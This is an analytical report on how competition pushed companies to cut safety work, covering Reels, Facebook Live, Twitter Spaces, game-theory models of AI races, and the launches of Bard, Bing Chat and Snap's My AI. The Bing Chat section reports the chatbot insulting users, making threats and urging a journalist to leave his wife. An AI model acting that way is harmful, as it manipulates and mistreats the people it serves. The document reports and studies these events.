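In an October 2022 interview quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg admits he missed a social networking trend* (Mellor, 2022), Zuckerberg said he had expected short video to be just "a shorter version of YouTube". He had "sort of missed" that people would care less about who made a video than about how good it was, and would then send the best ones to their friends. Facebook's daily users had fallen for the first time in the last quarter of 2021, and Meta's shares had lost about two thirds of their value since September 2021. An executive who has underestimated one shift that badly may be quick to treat the next popular feature as another such shift, and Zuckerberg reportedly returned to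 the subject years later when discussing AI chatbots.

Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, told the BBC that Reels launched without sufficient protections, according to a 2026 report republished by MyJoyOnline. Internal research found about 75% more bullying and harassment, 19% more hate speech and 7% more violence or incitement in comments on Reels than elsewhere on Instagram, according to SigmaLive's *Whistleblowers warn of social media algorithm risks*.

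Those figures are hard to interpret because Reels come from strangers, and people may be ruder to strangers than to friends even if moderation is equally good. The comparison shows that Reels needed more protection than other parts of Instagram, but it doesn't identify a safeguard that Meta skipped in order to launch sooner. There is also no published launch schedule from before TikTok's rise to compare with the actual one.

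A Meta engineer made a more direct accusation to the BBC. Meta had been limiting "borderline" content, meaning harmful but legal posts such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. He said senior management told staff to allow more of it to compete with TikTok, and "sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down", as quoted in OSnews' *Meta and TikTok let harmful content rise after evidence outrage drove engagement*. In Arise News's version, he described colleagues becoming "paranoid and reactive" and looking for anything that would add 2% or 3% to the next quarter's revenue.

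If that account is accurate, Meta loosened an existing safeguard because it was losing to a rival. That would be cutting corners, and it would show that competition can weaken safeguards long after launch. But the account is one engineer's recollection, and it concerns the rules for existing feeds more than the release of a copied feature.

### Facebook Live: a rushed launch and an unprepared company

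Facebook was already working on Facebook Live, which lets people broadcast video from their phones, when two similar apps, Meerkat and Periscope, came out in March 2015. Vadim Lavrusik, its product manager, said in Contently's *The Untold Story of Facebook Live* (2016) that he had pushed for live video for years and finally got one engineer in the autumn of 2014. When Meerkat and Periscope appeared, colleagues doubted that Facebook could compete with them, and he replied that it had the scale. His team released Live to celebrities on 5 August 2015, when he said the product "still wasn't in a great place". Facebook began opening it to ordinary users that December.

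The rush started in February 2016. Internal data showed that people watched live broadcasts three times as long as other videos and commented ten times as much. Zuckerberg put the media engineers into "lockdown", which meant working on nothing else, and the team grew from 12 people to more than 100. They had about two months to prepare for a worldwide launch in April. Some of the features they added came from rivals. Fortune (2016) traced the ability to doodle on videos to Snapchat and noted that the live reactions looked a lot like Periscope's fluttering hearts.

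By March 2017, people had broadcast at least 50 violent acts on Facebook Live, including murder, suicides and the beating of a mentally disabled teenager, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Benton Institute's *Facebook, Rushing Into Live Video, Wasn’t Ready for Its Dark Side*. The Journal's count had passed 60 by the following month (BloombergQuint, 2017). In 2019 a gunman broadcast a massacre in New Zealand on Facebook Live, which led to calls to shut the service down.

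Without the total number of broadcasts, we can't use the counts to work out how common violence was. Some of the videos also had public value. In July 2016, Diamond Reynolds streamed the aftermath of the police shooting of her fiancé, Philando Castile, and removing her video would have suppressed important news. In Cleveland in April 2017, the killer in one of the cases most associated with Facebook Live uploaded the video after the killing instead of streaming it (Fortune, 2017), and it stayed up for hours.

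Part of the four-link chain can be documented. Rivals had released live video, even if Facebook didn't get the idea from them. Zuckerberg believed live video was important, since he called it "a big shift in how we communicate". He also sped up the work, though no published schedule from before the lockdown shows how much sooner the launch came.

It is harder to say that Zuckerberg did so out of fear. The Journal, as Cynopsis retells it, explained that Facebook was losing younger users to Snapchat. The executives involved gave another reason in BuzzFeed News' *Why Facebook And Mark Zuckerberg Went All In On Live Video*. Fidji Simo, who then ran product for Facebook's video projects and later joined OpenAI, recalled an "a-ha moment" when Zuckerberg saw the usage figures and asked why the company wasn't putting far more resources into Live. Executives would rather talk about inspiration than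 fear, so I wouldn't take this entirely at face value. But a company with figures like those might have hurried even without competitors.

Facebook's safeguards for live video were weak. According to The Ringer (2016), Facebook was still experimenting in July 2016 with human monitors who checked some broadcasts once they had become popular, and Reynolds's video did not trigger a check. An unnamed source told the Journal that Facebook "didn't grasp the gravity of the medium" during planning, a remark CBS News repeated in *Violence on Facebook Live presents censorship dilemma*. Zuckerberg conceded in early 2017 that the problems had "outstripped our existing processes".

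There is no report of a particular safeguard that staff asked for and managers refused. "Didn't grasp the gravity" describes people who failed to think about a danger, perhaps because they were busy, rather than people who accepted it to beat a rival. With two more months, someone might have had time to ask what would happen when a murderer used the feature, but the team might also have spent that time on better video filters.

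### Twitter Spaces: staff warned, and managers went ahead

Clubhouse, an app for live audio conversations, launched in March 2020 and grew to 10 million active users during the pandemic. Twitter began testing its equivalent, Spaces, with selected hosts in December 2020. In May 2021 it let anyone with more than 600 followers host a conversation, according to Nieman Lab.

The Washington Post's *Twitter Spaces is being used by the Taliban and white nationalists*, from December 2021, gives the best account of what happened inside Twitter. The company had made Spaces its top priority and expanded the team from roughly a dozen people in 2020 to more than 100 by early 2021. Before the May launch, employees asked whether Twitter would scan conversations for rule violations. Managers said that the technology didn't exist and that Twitter's moderators couldn't listen to tens of thousands of conversations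 in many languages.

Some staff suggested slowing down to build better safety tools. Three employees told The Washington Post that managers dismissed them or left them out of meetings, and one remembered at least five meetings where someone raised the lack of moderation. Kayvon Beykpour, a senior executive, acknowledged in a presentation shortly before the launch that people would probably break the rules, according to someone who was there. He and other executives refused to delay.

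Within months, Taliban supporters and white nationalists were hosting conversations. Twitter relied on reports from users and on software that searched the titles of conversations for offensive words. The software missed one called "Ask a White Nationalist anything". It also missed one that drew 400 listeners, probably in part because its title misspelled a slur. Twitter's systems also recommended some of these conversations because they were popular, and the company blamed the recommendations on a bug.

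Twitter Spaces fits the chain better than Facebook Live does. Clubhouse came first, and the Post describes Twitter as racing against it. Executives were convinced that Spaces could revive a sluggish company, and employees said Twitter saw a chance to lead in a new medium, which is at least close to believing in a platform shift. Twitter then cut corners by releasing Spaces after managers refused staff requests for safeguards and more time, as several employees told the Post.

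Ignorance is also a weaker excuse for Twitter than it was for Facebook. Beykpour and the manager he chose to lead Spaces had both worked at Periscope, where users had already broadcast crimes live. In one case described by Real Life, a woman streamed an attack on her friend.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that Twitter hurried because of Clubhouse. At about the time Clubhouse was growing, the investment firm Elliott Management bought a large stake in Twitter and demanded that it develop products faster. Current and former employees blamed that pressure for a policy of "ship fast and learn in public". They said it had also affected other products, such as Tip Jar, a payment feature that exposed some people's home addresses. Tip Jar had nothing to do with Clubhouse, so Twitter might have rushed Spaces even without a rival. But investors were impatient partly because Twitter had fallen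 behind other companies, so the two pressures are difficult to separate completely.

Twitter said that nobody had good technology for scanning live audio. That may well have been true, but recording conversations and reviewing reported audio did not require a technical breakthrough. At first Twitter did not let hosts record their conversations, which made it nearly impossible for researchers to check what people had said. It later allowed recording and said it kept audio on its own servers for up to 90 days. It also set up a team to review audio after users reported it.

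The rush may not have helped Spaces succeed, either. Its audience fell from more than 1.5 million listeners in May 2021 to fewer than a million in July.

### Why live formats were riskier than Stories

Nobody seems to have made a comparable case against Instagram Stories, although it was the most blatant copy. The format gave people few new ways to hurt each other. Instagram already hosted photos and short videos, and its tools for handling reports and removing posts could work on Stories too. Stories originally had no likes or comments, which Systrom presented as a relief for users who worried about their like counts. Disappearing posts can make it harder for a victim to keep evidence, but this is a much smaller problem than a livestreamed murder.

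Moderators have much less time to protect viewers of a live broadcast than viewers of a Story. Suppose they need 30 minutes to find and remove a violent video. If someone posts it as a Story, moderators remove it 23 and a half hours before it would have expired, and most of the people who would have seen it never do. If someone broadcasts it live for ten minutes, the whole live audience has seen it before moderators can remove it. Removing the recording still protects later viewers, but moderators would need to work many times faster to protect the live audience.

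Audio adds another difficulty, because software can search text for slurs directly but must first transcribe speech. If 10,000 conversations were going on at once, having people listen to all of them would take about five times as many moderators as Twitter had. Emerson Brooking, who studies extremism at the Atlantic Council, told the Post that Twitter had spent six years building procedures for removing dangerous content and then created "a whole new platform where those procedures don't work".

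Clubhouse had similar trouble with extremists, and Periscope had violent broadcasts too. The companies that copied their formats therefore copied the hazard as well, which is a simple case of correlated risk. Copying made the hazard worse mainly through scale, because Facebook could offer live video to well over a billion users, far more than Periscope had.

Live video and live audio were also the features that companies copied fastest, within months instead of years, so it is hard to tell from these cases how much of the harm came from rushing and how much came from the live format. A slow, careful launch of live video would still have led to some horrifying broadcasts.

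A company that can't yet moderate a format can limit who uses it. For its first four months, Facebook Live was open only to celebrities and other verified users, who were few and had reputations to lose. Facebook seems to have chosen them more for publicity than for safety, and it opened the service to everyone else before it could reliably monitor their broadcasts.

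## 2013 to 2022: the first models of an AI race

Researchers can use a mathematical model to add or remove rivals and work out what each competitor would do. They can't rerun real events this way, for example to see whether Twitter would have launched Spaces more carefully without Clubhouse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented an early model of such competition, in which teams race to build the first very powerful AI. A journal published it in 2016.

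### Why each team cuts safety

The race works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

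A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much worse the team considers a rival's win than its own. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *μ* and *e* are both 1, and nobody knows anyone's capability. If both teams choose total safety, each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its expected payoff is 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. At that point, moving to either 0.4 or 0.6 would lower a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all races now end in disaster.

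The general formula comes from the same comparison. Suppose there are *n* teams and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. The team therefore gains *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

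*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or when *s* is 1, if the formula gives a higher number. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each team is now less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose total safety.

### The danger of knowing a rival's progress

Armstrong and colleagues also modeled teams with more information. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take risks.

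If every capability is public, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on the size of its lead, *Δ*. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than *Δ* below *s*. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to the second team, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, any safety level above 0.2 gives the second team a reason to overtake.

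The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Raising *μ* also reduces the risk, because it spreads capabilities further apart and makes cutting safety less likely to change who wins. Later researchers paid the most attention to the result in the third row, that bitter rivals can be more dangerous when they know each other's progress. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, but when they know everything, the winner is reckless whenever the two are close. The last row shows that when enmity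 is lower, knowing each other's progress can be safer than knowing only their own.

Adding teams never makes the race safer if no team knows any team's capability, or if every team knows them all. If each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to have low capability.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through trust, shared technology or mergers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies another approach, a promise by firms to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If a firm valued those donations as highly as profits, promising to give away half would cut its effective enmity from 1 to 0.5. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and public capabilities, that would cut the risk from 67% to 42%. Real companies presumably value donations less than profits, so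 the effect would be smaller.

### Many rounds instead of one

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and earn nothing until the race ends. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), firms choose again in every round and earn money during the race.

A safe firm pays a cost *c* in each round and works at speed 1. An unsafe firm avoids the cost and works at a faster speed, *v*. The firms divide a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. With probability *p*, someone discovers the unsafe work, and the unsafe firms earn nothing in that round. If *k* of *N* firms are safe, each firm's payoff for the round is:

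- Safe: (1 − *p*) · *b*/(*k* + *v*(*N* − *k*)) + *p* · *b*/*k* − *c*
- Unsafe: (1 − *p*) · *vb*/(*k* + *v*(*N* − *k*))

If all firms are safe, each gets *b*/*N* − *c*. The formulas assume that investigators catch either all the unsafe firms or none of them.

In an example with three firms, the market is worth 12, safety costs 1, and an unsafe firm moves at speed 2 instead of 1 but has a 10% chance of being discovered. If one firm is unsafe, the speeds are 1, 1 and 2, so it takes half the market. It gets 6 if nobody finds out and nothing if someone does, an average of 5.4. Each safe firm gets 3 if nobody finds out and 6 if someone does, an average of 2.3 after subtracting the cost of safety.

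| Unsafe firms | Payoff to each safe firm | Payoff to each unsafe firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | – |
| 1 | 2.30 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 2.36 | 4.32 |
| 3 | – | 3.60 |

Firms that are always unsafe also face a risk, *r*, of a disaster that wipes out their earnings. If *r* is 25%, three unsafe firms earn an average of 2.70 each, less than the 3.00 they would earn if all were safe. But each firm earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other two do. For example, it earns 4.05 if it is the only unsafe one. The round is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. If better inspections raised the chance of discovery above one in three, with *r* still at 25%, no firm would gain by being the first to cut safety.

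Repeated interaction can also change the outcome. In Han and colleagues' model, some firms are conditionally safe, meaning they start out safe and stay safe only as long as everyone else does. The simulation tracked which strategies spread when firms tend to copy whichever one earns more.

### Short races and long races

The first firm to finish the last round wins a prize (*B*). Han and colleagues mostly set the prize at 10,000 and the market in each round at 4. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so little else matters. Over a million rounds, it is worth only 0.01 per round, so firms care about their regular income.

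In a short race between two firms, both do better if both are safe whenever the disaster risk *r* is above 1 − 1/*v*, which is 50% when the speed *v* is 2. But an unsafe firm facing a safe one takes the whole prize, and retaliation comes too late to matter. Unsafe behavior therefore spreads unless *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), or about 83%. Between 50% and 83%, firms cut safety even though they would all be better off if none did, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation. The upper limit rises to 91% with three firms and 96% with five, because one unsafe firm is enough to win the race. Below 50%, the firms gain more from speed than they lose from disasters, so Han and colleagues would not regulate them.

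In a long race, a conditionally safe firm loses a little in the first round and then matches its rival for the rest. In simulations with a disaster risk of 60%, unsafe firms dominated short races, while safe and conditionally safe firms dominated long ones.

In a long race, the remaining problem can be too much caution. At a disaster risk of only 10%, the three firms in the example would each earn 3.24 if all were unsafe and 3.00 if all were safe, but conditionally safe firms still have the advantage over unsafe ones in the model. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for instance by monitoring less.

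That advice is hard to apply to consumer products. The model defines social welfare as the firms' average payoff, so it leaves out harm to users. The formulas also apply the disaster risk only to firms that are always unsafe. A conditionally safe firm that turns unsafe in response to a rival faces no such risk, which makes the conditional strategy look better than it should. When Han and colleagues assumed that a disaster would affect all the firms equally, the long-race problem disappeared.

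The distinction between short and long races is still useful for understanding fear of a platform shift. Companies that release one chatbot after another and collect subscriptions are in something like a long race. But an executive who thinks the next feature will decide who owns the market believes the race is short. That belief alone could lead the company to cut corners, even if there is no final prize.

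The simulations also assume that every firm competes with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues found much less unsafe behavior when a few firms had far more competitors than the rest (*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, 2020). That might let regulators concentrate on those few. But the largest chatbot companies all compete directly with one another, which is closer to Han's original setting.

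### What rewards a company for being safe

Askell and colleagues, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, argued that a company certain to be first would invest in safety as much as customers, liability law and regulation made worthwhile.

A rival makes delay more expensive. Suppose another month of testing would save a company $5 million in lawsuits and lost sales but cost it $2 million in revenue. Without a rival, the company should run the tests. If a competitor is about to launch, and the delay would also lose the company $4 million worth of customers, delay would cost $6 million in total and the company should skip the tests, even though customers, courts and regulators are as strict as before. If greater liability doubled the savings from testing to $10 million, the company should run the tests after all.

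Askell and colleagues expect all three forces to be weaker for AI than for most products. Customers can't easily judge the safety of a neural network, and if they wait for accidents to reveal it, some of them will be hurt. Many of the people at risk aren't customers, such as defendants whom a court assesses with biased software. Liability has limits because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Regulators may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules, and companies can move to countries with looser ones.

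Competition that hurts companies is often good for everyone else. In a price war, the companies would all prefer to keep prices high, but customers benefit from the low prices. Askell and colleagues think a race on safety can instead leave both the companies and the public worse off. They list five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the four payoffs in a game like the prisoner's dilemma. For instance, cooperation is easier if a company that keeps its safeguards loses little when the others cut theirs.

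Askell and colleagues make their argument deliberately pessimistic. They assume at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and they mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They don't believe companies are like this, and they warn that treating them this way can be self-fulfilling.

They also point out that AI development may have no finish line. Companies would then be racing to stay ahead, and one with a large lead would have less reason to trade safety for speed.

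### When luck helps decide the winner

In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their model is about two states developing a dangerous military technology. If one leads by *d* after subtracting its safety investment from its capability, it wins with probability

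1/(1 + exp(−*md*))

The number *m* is called decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50. Armstrong's model is the limit as *m* becomes infinite.

This changes the result about information. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* was above 6 and safer when it was below 6. States have little reason to take risks if they know they are far apart. If they know they are close, they do have a reason, but it weakens quickly as luck becomes more important, because a small cut in safety no longer decides who wins. States that don't know where they stand keep taking risks. Knowing no one's capability, not even one's own, was still at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

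Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. By 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when the United States learned of the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows that a mistaken belief that a rival is ahead can drive a race, but the missile counts don't measure how carefully each side built its missiles.

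They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a variation on an existing one. Copying a rival's feature fits that description well. Once a rival has shown that a feature works, a company can be fairly confident that extra engineers and shorter reviews will get its own version out sooner. If the model carries over to products, companies are therefore especially tempted to cut safety when they copy.

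Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When no state knows any state's capability, including its own, and enmity is 0.9, states in their model choose up to 45% less safety if the loser contributes half of the overall risk. Each state's caution then protects it less, so it has less reason to be cautious. Consumer AI resembles this version more closely, because people also use products from the companies in second and third place.

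### Leaders and laggards

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which the competitors can wait. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and at any time each can deploy the most powerful version it can build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. A state that waits until it has mastered the technology can deploy it without risk, but its rival may win first.

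A state that is behind usually waits if it doesn't greatly mind losing or if its current version has little chance of winning. If losing would be terrible and its version has a real chance, it deploys early and accepts the risk. In that case, catching up makes the race safer, because the state can then compete with a version it understands. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. Runners who are neck and neck can win honestly, and those far behind give up, but a runner who is only somewhat behind may be unable to win without a shortcut.

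In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a public race is most dangerous when the leaders are level. Each team has one chance to win, so two equal teams both cut safety. The results differ mainly because equal rivals in the later model can wait, or use a safer version, and still hope to win.

Making a technology safer can also increase the overall chance of a disaster, because states become more willing to deploy it. In an example with low enmity, both states always deployed their most powerful version if it had less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waited, and above 20% the leader waited too. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. A large enough reduction still makes the race safer. Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous in this model.

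Most of the paper is about disasters that hurt both sides, but the main results also hold when the harm falls mostly on whoever deployed the technology. Even that case differs considerably from a chatbot that hurts its users while its maker keeps the profits.

### Features and copying

In most of these models, the race ends when someone wins a final prize. Han's firms also earn money each round, but their race still ends. Competition between the social media companies had no such end, and Instagram overtook Snapchat with a feature it released three years after Snapchat did. The models also don't distinguish between risky features, such as live video, and ordinary ones, such as Stories. A company chooses how carefully to build, but not which feature to build.

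These models also leave out copying a rival's work. Han's firms imitate each other's decisions about safety, but no company learns how to build something by looking at a competitor's product. Adding this kind of copying could make a race safer, since being first is worth less if rivals can soon catch up.

Copying could also make companies more tempted to cut safety work. Suppose the first company spends 12 months building a feature and two months testing it. A rival that copies the design might build its version in three months, but it can't copy the tests, because it has to run them on its own product. If those tests also take two months, skipping them would save the copier two fifths of its total time, compared with a seventh for the first company.

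## 2022 to 2024: rival companies respond to ChatGPT

When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a conversational model called LaMDA, which it had introduced in 2021 and let a small number of people try. Google had done most of the building, so the work it could still shorten was mostly testing and approval.

### Why Google held its chatbots back

At a staff meeting in December 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its AI head, Jeff Dean, said the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried that a chatbot would give wrong answers that sounded right. Gizmodo adds that employees had asked whether Google was losing its edge to less cautious companies, and that the executives thought small startups had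 less to lose from mistakes. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) quotes another senior executive, James Manyika, on the technology's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges".

The worry about reputation turned out to be reasonable. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

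But before ChatGPT, Google also lost very little by waiting. The antitrust ruling *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024) describes a 2020 experiment in which Google deliberately made its search results worse for about three months. The drop in quality was equivalent to losing twice the information in Wikipedia, yet search revenue fell by less than 1%. A Google executive testified that a much bigger drop might have driven many more people away. Still, a company whose users barely react to worse results has little reason to rush out a risky improvement. Meyer (2023) takes a less flattering view of Google's restraint in *Google's search dominance made it complacent*.

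### The code red and the launch of Bard

Google's leadership declared a "code red" in the same month that Pichai and Dean defended moving conservatively. According to a New York Times report republished by Khaleej Times, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came back for several meetings about ChatGPT, which looked like the first notable threat in decades to a search business worth $149 billion. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, a panel of senior executives met to review Google's AI plans. Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023, as well as a version of its search engine with chatbot features.

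The Times also saw a slide presentation about how Google would speed up its reviews. A "Green Lane" process pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI products faster. Teams building AI would find ways to conduct their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Google still prioritized accuracy and safety for the chatbot version of search, but it set lower standards for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as hateful or dangerous content rather than prevent them.

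*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. It reports that Google scored its products' readiness in several categories. In December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that a score of 80% or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, where the team might otherwise have aimed for 99%. She said engineers still had to reach 100% in areas such as child safety.

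One employee who tried Bard before its launch called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third that its scuba diving advice could kill someone. Nearly 7,000 people viewed a message that an employee posted in February 2023 asking Google not to launch Bard. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards and called it an "experiment".

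Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Some employees thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. At the launch, Pichai told staff to expect plenty of feedback and promised to keep improving Bard, Fortune (2023) reported.

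All four links of the chain have good evidence here:

1. ChatGPT was a rival's product.
2. The founders' return and the code red show that executives thought it might change how people search.
3. The court found that Google "accelerated" Bard and began its public pilot one day before Microsoft announced its own search chatbot. The finding cites testimony by a Google search executive, so it doesn't depend on anonymous staff.
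4. Google shortened its reviews and went ahead after its own reviewers had said that Bard wasn't ready.

The fourth link has some limits. Gennai's remark about fairness scores was a suggestion at a meeting, and Bloomberg doesn't give the scores Bard received. According to two employees, most AI ethics reviews at Google were voluntary even before ChatGPT, so the earlier standard wasn't always strict. Bard also made things up because of the technology it used, as every chatbot did at the time. More review could have delayed the launch or produced better warnings, but it probably couldn't have fixed the problem. Competition explains why Google released Bard in March 2023 despite this fault.

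Accounts differ slightly on which competitor alarmed Google. At the antitrust trial, the Justice Department argued that Google stopped hesitating and declared the code red once Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing became public, according to Fortune (2023). The Times and Bloomberg both place the change in December, soon after ChatGPT appeared. The government had a reason to stress Microsoft, because it was arguing that competition in search makes Google innovate.

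The judge accepted this argument about Bard, although he didn't find that Google had otherwise stopped innovating. He called the arrival of generative AI in search "perhaps the clearest example of competition advancing search quality". His ruling didn't consider whether Bard was safe, and Google's ethics staff saw the hurry to release it as a danger. Both views could be right, since people got a useful product sooner but it had been through less review.

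### Bing Chat and the limit on long conversations

Microsoft announced Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 and began letting in people from a waiting list. The chatbot used a model from OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, so Microsoft wasn't copying a competitor in the ordinary sense. It wanted to beat Google, which handled nearly 90% of American searches, while Bing handled about 6%. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". That sounds more like a company attacking a rival than one afraid of being left behind, but Microsoft had already missed the shift to mobile phones, so both motives may have played a part.

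Within days, users posted conversations in which Bing Chat insulted them, insisted on obvious mistakes and made threats. In the best-known case, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for about two hours. It called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

Microsoft had some warning that its chatbot could misbehave. In November 2022, about a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a test version of its chatbot, also called Sydney, was rude. Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India for some time, and in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that the company had tried out an early version of GPT-4 there without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that some of the tests had included an early version of the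 model. The Wall Street Journal also reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more work on the model's tendency to give inaccurate or bizarre answers.

A company can't predict from a rude answer in a small test that its chatbot will declare its love to a journalist. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and that it hadn't fully expected people to use a search tool for open-ended chat. This is believable, because a tester who asks a few questions about holidays or laptops won't have a conversation long enough to cause the problem.

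On 17 February, ten days after the announcement, Microsoft adopted a simple remedy, limiting users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. It said that most people found their answers within five questions and that only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages. Microsoft could therefore have started with a limit, with almost no inconvenience to ordinary users, and raised it as it learned more. It began raising the limit within days of setting it.

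Bing Chat fits the chain less well than Bard does. The first link is weak because Google had not yet released a chatbot. The second is supported, since Microsoft clearly believed that AI could change search. For the third, OpenAI's warning suggests haste, but there is no previously planned launch date to compare with the actual one, and the Indian tests show that Microsoft was working on a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. The missing limit is decent evidence for the fourth. The desire to beat Google probably affected how soon Microsoft launched, but the failure to test long conversations looks more like an ordinary mistake that a company could make without any rival.

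### Snap's My AI and its five risk assessments

Snap, the maker of Snapchat, released My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology, on 27 February 2023. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later investigated how Snap had assessed the risks. As a result, My AI is one of the few chatbots from this period with a public record of its pre-launch paperwork.

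British law requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The company has to describe what it will do with the data, explain why this is necessary, assess the risks and set out how it will reduce them. If the assessment shows that the risk would still be high despite these measures, the company must consult the ICO before going ahead.

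According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023 and launched My AI on 27 February, three days after finishing its first assessment. At first only subscribers to Snapchat+, a paid version of the app, could use it. Snap offered My AI to everyone in the UK on 19 April, a day before it met the ICO to discuss the feature.

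Starting with subscribers might look like a cautious trial. Snap said it sometimes releases features to them first to see how its most engaged users react. But these users were younger than Snapchat's users as a whole:

| UK users | Share aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|
| All daily Snapchat users | 14.5% |
| Daily Snapchat+ subscribers, March 2023 | 25.5% |
| Daily My AI users, 1 March to 18 April 2023 | 35.5% |
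| Monthly My AI users, April 2023 | 13% |

During the trial, more than a third of the people using My AI on a given day were minors. The first two rows show that the trial group was unusually young, though the last figure counts monthly users and so isn't directly comparable with the one above it. Limiting a launch protects people less if those most at risk are the most likely to take part.

In October 2023 the ICO said in a preliminary notice that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of My AI before launching it. *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) quotes the commissioner, John Edwards, on "a worrying failure" to identify the risks to children and other users. The ICO provisionally thought that Snap had failed to explain how generative AI changed the data it handled, or to assess the risks of aiming advertising at teenagers and of processing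 sensitive information on a large scale. It warned that Snap might have to stop offering My AI in the UK until it had done an adequate assessment, but stressed that nobody should yet conclude that Snap had broken the law.

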